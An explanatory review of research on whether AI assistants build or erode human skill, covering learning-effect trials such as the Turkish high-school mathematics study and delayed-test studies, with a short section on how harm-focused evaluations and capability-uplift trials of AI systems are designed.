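# Measuring whether AI assistance builds or erodes human skill, alongside tests for harm

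## What is measured, and why good work with AI does not show learning

Most research on AI assistants such as ChatGPT is about how well people work while using them. A smaller body of research is about whether people end up more or less able to do the work themselves. Researchers in education, medicine and economics have run trials to find out. Safety researchers test AI systems for harm by checking whether they produce dangerous content or help people do dangerous things. Some of these tests also measure what a person can do with an AI available, so the two fields share some methods.

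A student who usually solves 12 of 20 algebra homework problems might solve 16 with a chatbot open. The rise shows only that the student and the chatbot together solve more problems than the student alone. She may have learned a method from the chatbot's explanations. She may have copied four answers and learned nothing. Or she may have let the chatbot do steps that an hour of struggling would have taught her, and be worse off than if she had never opened it.

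### The terms

Driving with satellite navigation illustrates the main terms. A newcomer's *assisted performance* is how quickly she reaches an address in town with the device on, and her *unassisted performance* is how quickly she reaches it with the device off. *Augmentation* means that she arrives sooner with the device than without it, whether or not she ever learns the streets. If many newcomers spend a month driving with the device, many others spend it driving with a paper map, and all of them then drive without help, the *learning effect* of practising with the device is the difference between the two groups' average times on those unaided drives.

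The psychologists Pan and Bjork (2020) define *retention* as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years, and *transfer* as applying them outside the situations in which they were learned. For a driver, retention is how much of the town she still knows after a winter away, and transfer is using what she learned on other trips to find an address she has never driven to. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill someone already had, as when a driver who knew the town by heart no longer does after years of following a navigation device.

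"Unassisted" here means without the AI, though other tools may be allowed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) is a proposal for testing what people learn from AI fact-checkers. Trattner points out that a closed-book test and a test with ordinary web search measure different capabilities, though both can exclude AI.

### The basic trial

To measure a learning effect, researchers give a group of learners a pretest, which records what they can do at the start. A random draw then decides who practises with AI and who practises without it, so that only chance separates the groups beforehand. Afterwards everyone sits the same test with no AI. The rest is subtraction:

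learning effect = mean test score after practice with AI − mean test score after practice without AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 211 undergraduates. Each student drew one of three unfamiliar topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing), answered five questions on it, and then had up to 35 minutes to study it and write an essay. One group could use any AI tool and the other could use none. Everyone then answered five new questions without AI. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, whose mean was 56.3 per cent.

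About 30 per cent of the students with access never used the chatbot, but the comparison includes them. Students who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't, so dropping the non-users would undo the random assignment. The 7.2 points are therefore the average effect of having access, across users and non-users.

A trial can also come out the other way. The numbers below are invented. Two groups of 100 pupils take part, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points at every stage.

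| Invented trial: mean score out of 100 | Practised with AI | Practised without AI | Gap in points | Gap in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest, no AI for anyone | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice | 80 | 60 | +20 | +1.0 |
| Test, no AI for anyone | 50 | 56 | −6 | −0.3 |

Anyone who saw only the practice row would recommend the chatbot. The learning effect is in the bottom row, and it is negative.

The last column uses the *standard deviation* (SD), which measures how spread out scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie within one SD of the mean. Dividing a gap by the SD lets researchers compare tests with different scales and difficulty. Here, −6 divided by 20 gives −0.3 SD, which puts the average pupil from the AI group at about the 38th percentile of the other group. MDRC, an American research organisation, describes the usual calculation, which pools the SD of both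 groups. Contractor and Reyes instead divide by the SD of the group without AI, so their 7.2 points become 0.28 SD.

Whether 0.3 SD is a large effect depends on the benchmark. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but the Center for Global Development notes that these cut-offs come from social psychology experiments done more than fifty years ago, mostly on American students. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) looked instead at education trials, found a median effect of 0.10 SD, and proposed calling anything above 0.20 large and anything below 0.05 small. Failure is also common, as *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) found that 36 per cent of effects fell below 0.05.

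By that standard, the invented pupils' loss and the gain that Contractor and Reyes measured are both large. The comparison needs caution, because Kraft's figures come from standardised achievement tests, while Contractor and Reyes asked five questions on a topic the students had encountered within the hour. Large effects are easier to produce on a test so close to the lesson. On this one, a single study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 SD.

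The AI group in the invented trial gained less than the others, but the table does not show that they lost skill. If the pretest and the final test were equally hard, their score rose from 40 to 50. Trattner insists on this distinction, since people can score lower than a comparison group without having declined from where they started. To show deskilling, a researcher needs comparable measurements of unassisted work before and after, and some way to rule out other causes of a fall. As an example of skill fading through disuse, Trattner cites research finding that pilots in automated cockpits lose skills they seldom practise, above all mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures.

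The measured learning effect also depends on the comparison group. In a hypothetical example from Trattner, people who practised checking claims with AI later get 70 per cent right on their own, as do people who practised without AI, while people who did no extra practice get 60 per cent. Practising with AI therefore shows no gain over ordinary practice but a gain of ten percentage points over no extra practice. A school deciding whether to replace homework needs the first comparison, and an adult who would otherwise not practise needs the second.

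### Why practice scores mislead

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance during practice long before chatbots existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of experiments on the difference in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define "learning" as relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer, and "performance" as what an observer sees during practice or straight after it. The two can move in opposite directions. In one experiment, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those who worked on one shape at a time solved more problems during practice than those who got the shapes in mixed order, but the mixed group did better a week later.

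A 1968 experiment is closer to the case of an AI assistant. People learned to track a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided them. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, it did worse than the unguided group and no better than people who had only watched.

Part of the explanation is that recalling something strengthens the memory of it, and help can remove the need to recall. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study in which some people read a passage twice while others read it once and then tried to write down what they remembered. The rereaders recalled more after five minutes, but the people who had practiced recalling the passage remembered more after two days and after a week. In the basic trial, then, a test without AI given minutes after practice can still make the easier method look better than it is. Trattner's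 protocol suggests waiting one to two weeks, and longer where the concern is months of use.

A poor practice score can mislead too. Rats that wandered a maze for ten days without reward seemed to learn nothing, but soon after food appeared they made about as few errors as regularly fed rats. Asking the learners doesn't help much either. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93 per cent of students wrongly judged cramming more effective than spaced study.

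Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, apply the argument to chatbots. They worry about *cognitive offloading*, which means handing mental work to a tool. Offloading can free attention for harder parts of a task, but a student who also hands over the planning and checking gets no practice at either. They criticise a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of 69 studies, which was meant to measure student learning and reported a gain of 0.7 standard deviations in "academic performance". A blog post, *The Wrong Test* (2026), relays a breakdown from the meta-analysis. Of the 51 studies behind the performance estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they allowed it, and only nine clearly prohibited it.

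Estimated gains are smaller when researchers require tests without AI. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments with unassisted tests and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The two analyses pool different studies, so the test conditions may not explain the whole drop from 0.7. For programming courses, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) estimates an average gain of 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average could be a loss. Results varied widely between studies, and the paper suggests that one reason is whether students still had the AI during the test, so this estimate is not a clean measure of unassisted performance.

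Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), whose results Contractor and Reyes summarise, taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions and gave some of them a code-writing AI. The AI group was 1.67 SD ahead during training. On the immediate test without AI, there was no detectable difference between the groups (−0.05 SD). A week later, the AI group may have been somewhat better at modifying code (0.41 SD), but that result was marginal. The AI group's advantage during training was much larger than any difference on the later tests.

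### When to help

Help can still benefit learners, since a pupil who is stuck without it may give up. Researchers measure *persistence*, the willingness to keep working on a hard problem, often by counting how many problems people skip. The psychologists Koedinger and Aleven, who studied computer tutors before the current chatbots, coined the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how much help to give and how much to hold back. In a passage quoted on LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* page, they decline to side with either direct instruction or discovery. They argue that the best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows. That is sensible, but it means the designer of a tutor has to run an experiment for each kind of lesson and learner.

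One common response is a *guided tutor*, an AI system set up to give hints and questions before answers, or instead of them. A Turkish trial in school mathematics compared one with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including that one, in which researchers randomly chose which learners to steer towards thinking with the AI instead of simply taking its answers. In four, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, one using a tutor with built-in support and one using written advice to students, steering made no clear difference to what the learners knew.

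### Testing for harm

*Harm-focused evaluation* tests whether an AI system produces dangerous content or helps people do harm. Much of it scores the model's outputs. Testers send the model a fixed set of requests, or try any way they can to draw out forbidden material (*red-teaming*). The replies are then marked by a person or by a *model judge*, a second AI model that scores conversations against written criteria. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google asking experts whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers can also look for *over-refusal*, where a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

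Scores like these do not settle whether anyone could act on the answers, or whether a web search would have served as well. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to measure what people can do with the model. They define *harmful capability uplift* as the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from the AI, beyond what ordinary tools already allow, and express it as a ratio:

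U = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

People in the group without the AI keep their search engines and documents, since taking those away would inflate the result. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for a third condition in which the AI does the task alone, to distinguish real collaboration from a person passing along the model's output. The result is the ratio of people's performance with the AI to their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that people perform five times as well with the AI. If nobody succeeds without the AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the system has made a new kind of attacker possible.

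A ratio is easy to read but does not show the starting success rate. A rise in success from 1 to 5 per cent gives U = 5, and so does a rise from 15 to 75 per cent, though the second leaves far more people able to do the task. In a small trial, an infinite value may also result from one lucky success. Reports should therefore give both success rates alongside the ratio.

Uplift is augmentation on a harmful task, so it differs from the learning effect. Uplift compares people who still have the AI with people who never had it. The learning effect compares two groups who both work without the AI, one of which practised with it earlier. The uplift formula gives 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33, for the invented pupils' practice scores, while their learning effect is −6 points.

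One trial can measure both kinds of effect. Trattner proposes randomly assigning people again after practice to answer new questions with or without the tool, then testing everyone later without it. Trials of uplift, such as those with novices in a biology laboratory, can omit the later test, because people could cause harm while using the chatbot even if they couldn't without it.

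## School mathematics in Turkey: better practice, worse exam

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a version of the basic trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. In mathematics lessons in the autumn of 2023, some classes practised with an unrestricted chatbot, some with a guided AI tutor, and some with textbooks and no AI. Both AI tools raised scores during practice, but neither raised them on the exam that followed. Students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did worse on that exam than those who had used textbooks.

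### The lessons and the groups

The team's earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the lessons. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems with whatever help their group had, and afterwards sat an exam without laptops, books or notes. Practice and exam both counted towards their grades, so students had reason to take the exam seriously but also to get practice answers by any means available.

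Teachers matched every exam problem to a practice problem on the same idea. In one grade 9 practice problem, dividing a number A by 6 gives a quotient B and a remainder of 5, and dividing B by 5 leaves a remainder of 4. Students had to find the remainder when A is divided by 15. Since B has the form 5k + 4, A is 6(5k + 4) + 5, or 30k + 29, and the remainder is 14. In the matching exam problem, dividing a number of cookies by 9 gives the number of packages and a remainder of 8, and dividing the number of packages by 8 leaves a remainder of 7. The same substitution gives 72k + 71 cookies, so the remainder on division by 18 is 17. Students who had worked out the practice problem could use the same method here, which they would not have learned by copying the answer "14". The exam therefore tested transfer, but only to closely similar problems.

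The comparison group practised as usual, with course books and notes and no devices. The other two groups got laptops with a chat window running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The researchers gave the unrestricted chatbot, GPT Base, the text of the problem and told it to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. For the guided tutor, GPT Tutor, they added the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, with advice on how to respond to each mistake. They also told it to ask what the student had tried, offer hints in small steps and never give the full solution. GPT Tutor therefore differed from GPT Base both in having the right answer and in withholding it.

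The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups at random, within the limits set by the timetable and a stock of 52 laptops. The school had already placed students in regular classes at random, but not in honours classes, so the researchers left the honours classes out of the main analysis. That left 839 students who had completed a background survey: 320 in the comparison group, 242 with the unrestricted chatbot and 277 with the guided tutor. Students in the same class share a teacher and lessons, so they provide less information than the same number of independently sampled students would. The researchers accounted for this by calculating margins of error by class. Outside graders marked the papers without knowing which group they came from.

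### The scores behind the percentages

The trial's best-known results are that students scored 48 per cent higher in practice with the unrestricted chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the guided tutor, but 17 per cent lower on the exam after practising with the unrestricted chatbot. These percentages are relative to the comparison group's average, which was low.

| Score out of 100 | Ordinary practice | Unrestricted chatbot | Guided tutor |
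|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Difference from ordinary practice | | +13.7 (+48%) | +36.1 (+127%) |
| Exam without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Difference from ordinary practice | | −5.4 (−17%) | −0.4 (−1%) |

The scores for the two AI groups are the comparison group's average plus each tool's estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades, their teachers, the graders and the session. The problems were hard, and teachers took some of them from university entrance exams. Each exam had four problems, so the 5.4 points that students lost equal about a fifth of one problem. In standard deviations, the unrestricted chatbot's effect was 0.48 on practice and −0.19 on the exam, while the guided tutor's was 1.26 on practice and −0.01 on the exam. The 0.19 loss is just below the 0.20 that Kraft proposed as the threshold for a large effect.

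The often-repeated figure of 17 per cent is uncertain. The standard error that Bastani and colleagues report implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss of about 1 to 10 points. The estimate also depends on the method. A simpler analysis, which the researchers registered before the trial, compared the groups' average scores and gave a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11 per cent. Other versions, which added students or background variables, gave losses of between 4.1 and 6.9 points. Every version shows a loss, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

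### Copied answers and wrong answers

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for why practising with a chatbot would lead to worse exam results. GPT-4 made many mistakes in mathematics in 2023, so students may have learned wrong methods from it. Or students may have used it as a "crutch", taking answers from it without doing the work that the exam would require.

The chat logs fit the crutch explanation. The researchers sorted each student's first message on each problem. With the unrestricted chatbot, between half and two thirds of these messages pasted in the question or asked for the answer, and only 8 to 15 per cent asked for help. With the guided tutor, students' habits changed over the semester, and by the fourth session they most often opened with their own attempt at an answer. They also spent about two minutes (13 per cent) longer in the chat per session. However, the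 guided tutor responded to requests for the answer only with a question, so some of this change may mean only that students learned what the tool would respond to.

To study the mistakes, the researchers asked the unrestricted chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51 per cent of the time, used a wrong method in 42 per cent of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8 per cent. The researchers then compared students' scores on problems the chatbot often got wrong with their scores on problems it rarely got wrong.

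During practice, students tended to repeat the chatbot's mistakes. On problems it always got right, access to it raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points, about the same as the guided tutor's 34. On problems it often got wrong, most or all of that gain disappeared. The guided tutor's large lead in practice therefore seems to have come mainly from the correct solutions that teachers had supplied, and less from its hints. The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered students' scores about as much as its wrong methods did. High-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch, so the researchers concluded that many were copying without reading closely.

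The pattern was much weaker on the exam. If the chatbot had taught students wrong methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions it had got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no statistically significant drop on these problems when the chatbot had used a wrong method, and only a marginal one when it had made an arithmetic slip. They took this as evidence that students lost ground mostly because they copied answers, rather than because the chatbot misinformed them.

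That is probably right, but the estimates don't rule out some harm from the chatbot's mistakes. On exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot always answered correctly, the estimated loss was 3.5 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. At the chatbot's average error rates, the remaining 2 points or so of the loss would be associated with its mistakes, and that share is just as uncertain. The case that copying caused the loss rests on the logs and the error patterns together. A direct test would have needed a third chatbot that had the correct solutions and gave them on request.

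### What students thought they had learned

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students who had used the unrestricted chatbot gave about the same ratings as the comparison group, although they scored lower on the exam. Students who had used the guided tutor rated their exam performance higher than the comparison group rated its own, although the two groups scored nearly the same. They also rated the practice period as more useful preparation, but their ratings of how much they had learned were not clearly higher.

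The survey also asked students how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the chatbot's help. Users of the unrestricted chatbot offered about 2.2 minutes more than the comparison group, and users of the guided tutor about 3.7 minutes more. These offers were reasonable, since the chatbot would very likely have raised their marks, but the students misjudged what they could do without it.

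Students can sometimes judge the effect of AI on their learning accurately. Contractor and Reyes asked undergraduates how much AI access had changed, or would have changed, their scores on a later test without AI. Students who had been given access estimated an average gain of 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9, while those without access expected a gain of 25.5. Experience with the tool may have corrected the undergraduates' expectations, but the Turkish students still misjudged its effect after four sessions, so surveying them would not have warned a school of the loss.

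### What the guided tutor achieved

Students with the guided tutor scored 36 points higher in practice than students with a textbook, but 0.4 points lower on the exam. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the exam difference runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so a small benefit is possible, but not one close to the improvement in practice. The students with the tutor may well have learned something in each session. However, they learned about as much as those with a textbook, and their practice scores did not reflect this.

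Both tools also narrowed the gap in practice scores between stronger and weaker students in the same class, and the unrestricted chatbot helped students with below-average grades the most. The researchers found no such narrowing on the exam. The help weaker students got with practice problems did not carry over.

Students who had used the guided tutor later scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who had used the unrestricted chatbot. Later writers sometimes count this as a success for the tutor. Contractor and Reyes, for example, list the trial among experiments in which steering students away from ready-made answers raised later scores. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which cites the trial in explaining the design of a campus tutor, cautions against reading the result as a learning gain over students without AI.

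If students already paste their homework into a chatbot, the trial gives a school good reason to offer the guided tutor instead. For students who work from textbooks, the trial gives no reason to expect that switching to the tutor would improve exam results, and the tutor requires extra work from teachers, who had to write solutions and likely mistakes for every problem.

### How far the result reaches

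The exam took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the trial did not measure retention. Over the following weeks, the loss could have faded as students revised, or grown if they remembered less of the work they had copied. The trial did not measure deskilling either, because students took no test on a topic before practising it. "Harm" here means they learned less than they would have with a textbook.

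All the students attended one school and studied one subject, at a time when chatbots were still new to them. Mathematics has definite answers that a student can copy in seconds. The researchers note that results may differ in subjects such as writing, which lack such clear standards, according to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), an account of the study for the psychology news site PsyPost. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, likewise warns against applying the 17 per cent figure to education in general.

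The guided tutor was also simple. "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering," Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan. It waited for students to ask and left the choice of problems to the lesson plan. Some of the same researchers have since tested a tutor in Taipei high schools that adapts the choice of problems to each student (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). They found that this raised scores on an exam taken without AI. But every student in that trial had an AI tutor, so it does not show whether a guided tutor beats ordinary practice.

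GPT-4 got half of the school's practice problems wrong, but it is several generations old, and current models can't be judged by its accuracy. A current chatbot would probably raise practice scores much more, as GPT-4 did on the problems it could solve. The effect on exam scores is harder to predict. Students would see fewer wrong methods and could get better explanations if they asked. But they would also have less reason to check an answer before copying it, and some of them may have been doing no mathematics besides that checking.

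## Undergraduates tested again after a delay: does the learning last?

Students in the Turkish study took the exam right after practice, so they had almost no time to forget. A later test can give a different result because an advantage measured that day may disappear within weeks.

In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, Akgun and Toker (2025) randomly assigned 123 information systems students to work on data privacy tasks with ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or no resources. After each task, everyone took a quiz without any tools. On the first quiz, which covered basic knowledge, the ChatGPT group averaged 82.6 points and the textbook group 66.0. Three weeks after the last task, the ChatGPT group averaged 65.5 on reworded questions and the textbook group 67.6. But on material from the second task, which asked students to apply the rules, the ChatGPT group fell only from 67.9 to 64.5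 and stayed almost 19 points ahead of the group with no resources.

### How a delayed test works

To measure retention, researchers test everyone again after a set delay, without AI and preferably without warning, since people who expect a test may study for it. The difference between the groups' scores is the learning effect at that date. Researchers also need an early test to tell whether the lower-scoring group learned less to begin with or forgot faster. But taking the early test is practice at recalling the material, so it may raise later scores.

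The main practical problem is that some students don't return for the second test. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but those who return may no longer be. Suppose the weakest students in the AI group skip it because they feel unprepared, while the students who skip it in the other group are busy. Even if both groups lose the same number of students, the AI group's average rises without anyone having learned more.

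Results are harder to trust when one group loses more students than the other. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI tutor for GCSE science in which 929 students took the pretest and 644 took the final test. The comparison group lost 33.2 per cent of its students and the AI group lost 27.7 per cent. The AI group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but some of that gap could be due to differences in which students stayed.

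### A gain after one week

Of the 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States who took part in Contractor and Reyes's study, 205 came back for the second session, on average seven days later. The researchers paid $5 for attending the first session alone and $50 for attending both, sent reminders and let students choose when to return. They had not told students to expect more tests. Only 5 per cent had looked up their topic in the meantime, and none reported studying it.

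Both groups could use the web while studying their topic and writing the first essay. Students in the AI group also had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, while the comparison group had no AI chatbot. In the second session, everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions and wrote another essay in 20 minutes, without any resources.

On the second test, the AI group scored 3.9 percentage points (0.21 SD) higher than the comparison group, which averaged 50.0 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.44 SD, just including zero. On the immediate test, the AI group had led by 7.2 points (0.28 SD). Its lead in points therefore fell by almost half, but that fall is also within the margin of error.

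These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. The March 2026 version reported an immediate gain of 0.25 SD. It reported the gain after a week as 0.27 SD in the introduction but 0.20 SD in the results section. The estimates differ slightly between versions, but all favour the AI group.

Cheating complicates the comparison between the two tests. About 1 per cent of the comparison group later admitted using unauthorised help on the first test, and access to AI raised that share by 9.6 percentage points. Nobody admitted cheating on the second test, and proctors caught nobody. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 17 to 22 per cent of the gain on the first test, while their March estimate was 40 per cent. The second test is therefore better evidence of learning than the first. Some of the apparent fading may have occurred because students stopped cheating, rather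 than because they forgot.

The gain was concentrated in the middle of the score range. With AI access, students were 10.6 percentage points more likely to get at least three of the five questions right on the first test, and 9.8 points more likely to get at least six of the ten right on the second. Access made less difference to the chance of a very high score. However, a middling score does not necessarily indicate middling ability. The March version also divided students by their college grades. Among those with lower grades, the gain from AI access was 0.40 SD at first but only 0.03 SD a week later. Among those with higher grades, the gain grew over the same week. The researchers call these comparisons suggestive, because the trial was too small to detect differences between subgroups reliably.

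#### What the students did with the time

Both groups spent about the same total time on the task. Students without AI reported spending 53.4 per cent of it on writing activities and 44.5 per cent on reading and searching. AI access lowered the writing share by 5.3 percentage points and raised the reading and searching share by 4.4, a shift of less than two minutes. In March, the researchers attributed about a fifth of the immediate gain to changes in how students used their time, but with a wide margin of error. The trial did not randomly vary how students divided their time, so it can't show that the shift caused the gain.

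Students' scores may also have depended on how they used the chatbot. According to the chat logs, 61 per cent of those who used it mainly asked for explanations or feedback, and a week later they scored 0.24 SD above the comparison group. Those who mainly had it write for them scored 0.24 SD below, but there were only seven of them. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, so those who used it differently may have differed in other ways.

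The second essays, written without AI, also suggest a lasting gain. Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 SD higher, though the interval again includes zero. The essay results are less stable than the test results. The March version reported no measurable effect on the quality of the first essays, while the October version reports a gain of 0.34 SD.

### A loss after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) reports the opposite result in a trial of 120 business undergraduates at a large Brazilian university. The students had two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute presentation for a small group of classmates. Half could use ChatGPT freely, though a short notice told them to check its claims and not to copy text. The other half could use notes, textbooks, libraries and ordinary web search, but no AI assistants.

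About 45 days later, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had studied with ChatGPT averaged 5.75 out of 10, and those who had studied without it averaged 6.85. The difference of 0.68 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12) is large for a test taken six weeks after one assignment.

Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the other. These similar numbers are reassuring, but Barcaui acknowledges that they do not rule out bias. The loss of 35 students could easily have changed the size of the effect. To explain all of it, though, the missing students from the ChatGPT group would have had to outscore those from the other group by about 2.7 points out of 10, which would be an extreme difference.

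Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the trial can't show this because it had no test straight after the presentations. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less in the first place. The paper's forgetting curves start both groups at 100 per cent and fall to their scores on day 45, so whichever group scores lower on day 45 will always appear to have forgotten faster.

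It is also unclear how closely the test matched what each student had studied. Barcaui assigned each student one topic, but the questions covered all the topics. Students may have learned about the others from their classmates' presentations, or already known something about them. If most questions were about topics a student had not prepared, it is hard to see how using ChatGPT for one topic could have lowered the total score so much.

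### Why the results might differ

| | Contractor and Reyes | Barcaui |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Learn a topic and write an essay | Research a topic and give a presentation |
| AI use | Optional; any AI tool, in a supervised lab | ChatGPT, used freely in students' own time |
| Comparison group | Web and reading, no AI; supervised | Web, notes and books, no AI; unsupervised |
| Study time | Up to 35 minutes | Two weeks, with hours chosen by the student |
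| Delay | About 7 days | About 45 days |
| Delayed test | 10 multiple-choice questions on the student's topic, plus an essay | 20 multiple-choice questions across all topics |
| Students tested after the delay | 205 of 211 | 85 of 120 |
| Difference with AI | +0.21 SD | −0.68 SD |

The two confidence intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Study time is the most plausible explanation. In the lab, students with AI had little reason to finish early, and they worked for about as long as the others. Barcaui's students could stop once their presentation was ready. Those with ChatGPT reported studying for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for those without it. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result may not carry over to ordinary coursework, because many students probably use AI to save time.

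Barcaui adjusted for study time, which reduced the gap from 1.10 to 0.65 points, and treats the remaining gap as evidence that ChatGPT did harm beyond shortening study. That conclusion is weak because students reported their own hours, and those who studied for a long time with ChatGPT may have differed from those who studied equally long without it. The published numbers are also inconsistent. The averages and spreads for study time imply a test statistic of about 11, but the paper reports 4.92. The interval around the adjusted gap is narrower than the unadjusted figures imply, although adjusting for study time, which differed so much between the groups, would normally widen it.

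Evidence from outside the two trials is mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links shorter study time on mathematics problems after ChatGPT's release to worse results on supervised tests. That study compares students before and after the release, without random assignment, so other changes could have contributed. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people randomly assigned to practise writing with AI put in less effort but improved more on a writing test the next day than people who practised without it. In another experiment in the same paper, people who only saw an AI-written cover letter did as well as people who had practised. Saving effort may do little harm when the AI's output is a good example to learn from.

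The longer delay could also matter, but ordinary forgetting would only shrink a gain towards zero. The gain would become a loss only if the AI group forgot faster than the other group. Akgun and Toker's ChatGPT group lost its lead on basic knowledge over three weeks, but it ended roughly level with the textbook group. *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026) followed 57 students in three groups and found no significant difference in how the groups' scores changed between the first test and a later one. With so few students, it could have missed a moderate difference.

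The comparison groups also differed. Barcaui gave the students without ChatGPT a one-page starting guide and advice on citations, which may have helped them. Nobody checked whether these students avoided AI, and most students in the trial already used it often. If some used it anyway and it did impair learning, the measured gap would be smaller than the true one. Contractor and Reyes had proctors in the room and chat logs, so they know much more about what their students did.

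Neither trial measured cognitive offloading directly. Barcaui suggests that students without ChatGPT did more rereading and self-testing, but did not record how anyone studied. Contractor and Reyes recorded what students asked the chatbot, but not how much thinking the students did themselves. Both trials taught new material, so they can't show whether AI erodes a skill that people have had for years. A study of colonoscopy in Poland tried to test that.

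A larger trial could separate the effects of study time and delay. It would randomly assign students to work with or without AI, either for a fixed period or for as long as they chose. It would then test a random half of each group after one week and the other half after six weeks.

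## A supervised mathematics tutor in British classrooms: transfer and message safety in one trial

In the Turkish trial, teachers prepared the guided tutor's solutions, but nobody read its messages before students did. In a trial by Google and the British education company Eedi, a teacher checked every message from the AI tutor before students saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) reports both what students learned and how often the AI's drafts contained errors or harmful content.

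### Hints, human tutors and checked drafts

The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Their classes already used Eedi's mathematics website for an hour a week. Each question on the site has one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer corresponds to a common misconception. For example, a student who chooses 2/5 as the sum of 1/2 and 1/3 has probably added the tops and bottoms separately.

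When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, the site offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a prewritten hint about their misconception each time. The other 74 entered a text chat with a tutor. For each chat, the site chose at random whether the tutor would work alone or supervise LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. In supervised chats, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers and did both kinds of chat, which looked the same to students.

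LearnLM had the right answer and an explanation of the student's misconception. Its instructions were to ask one question at a time and not to give the answer away.

### From the same question to the next topic

After the help, students tried the same question again. Those who were still wrong got two attempts at a new question on the same topic. Students then moved on to the next unit, whose new topic built on the last. The researchers recorded whether students corrected the mistake on the retry, whether they resolved the misconception by getting any of these attempts right, and whether they solved the first problem of the next unit.

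| Share of students succeeding (95% credible interval) | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) | 33.3% |
| Resolved the misconception | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) | 66.7% |
| Solved the first problem on the next topic | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) | 25% |

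A 95 per cent credible interval is the range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, according to the researchers' statistical model. The researchers adjusted the percentages for students' earlier performance.

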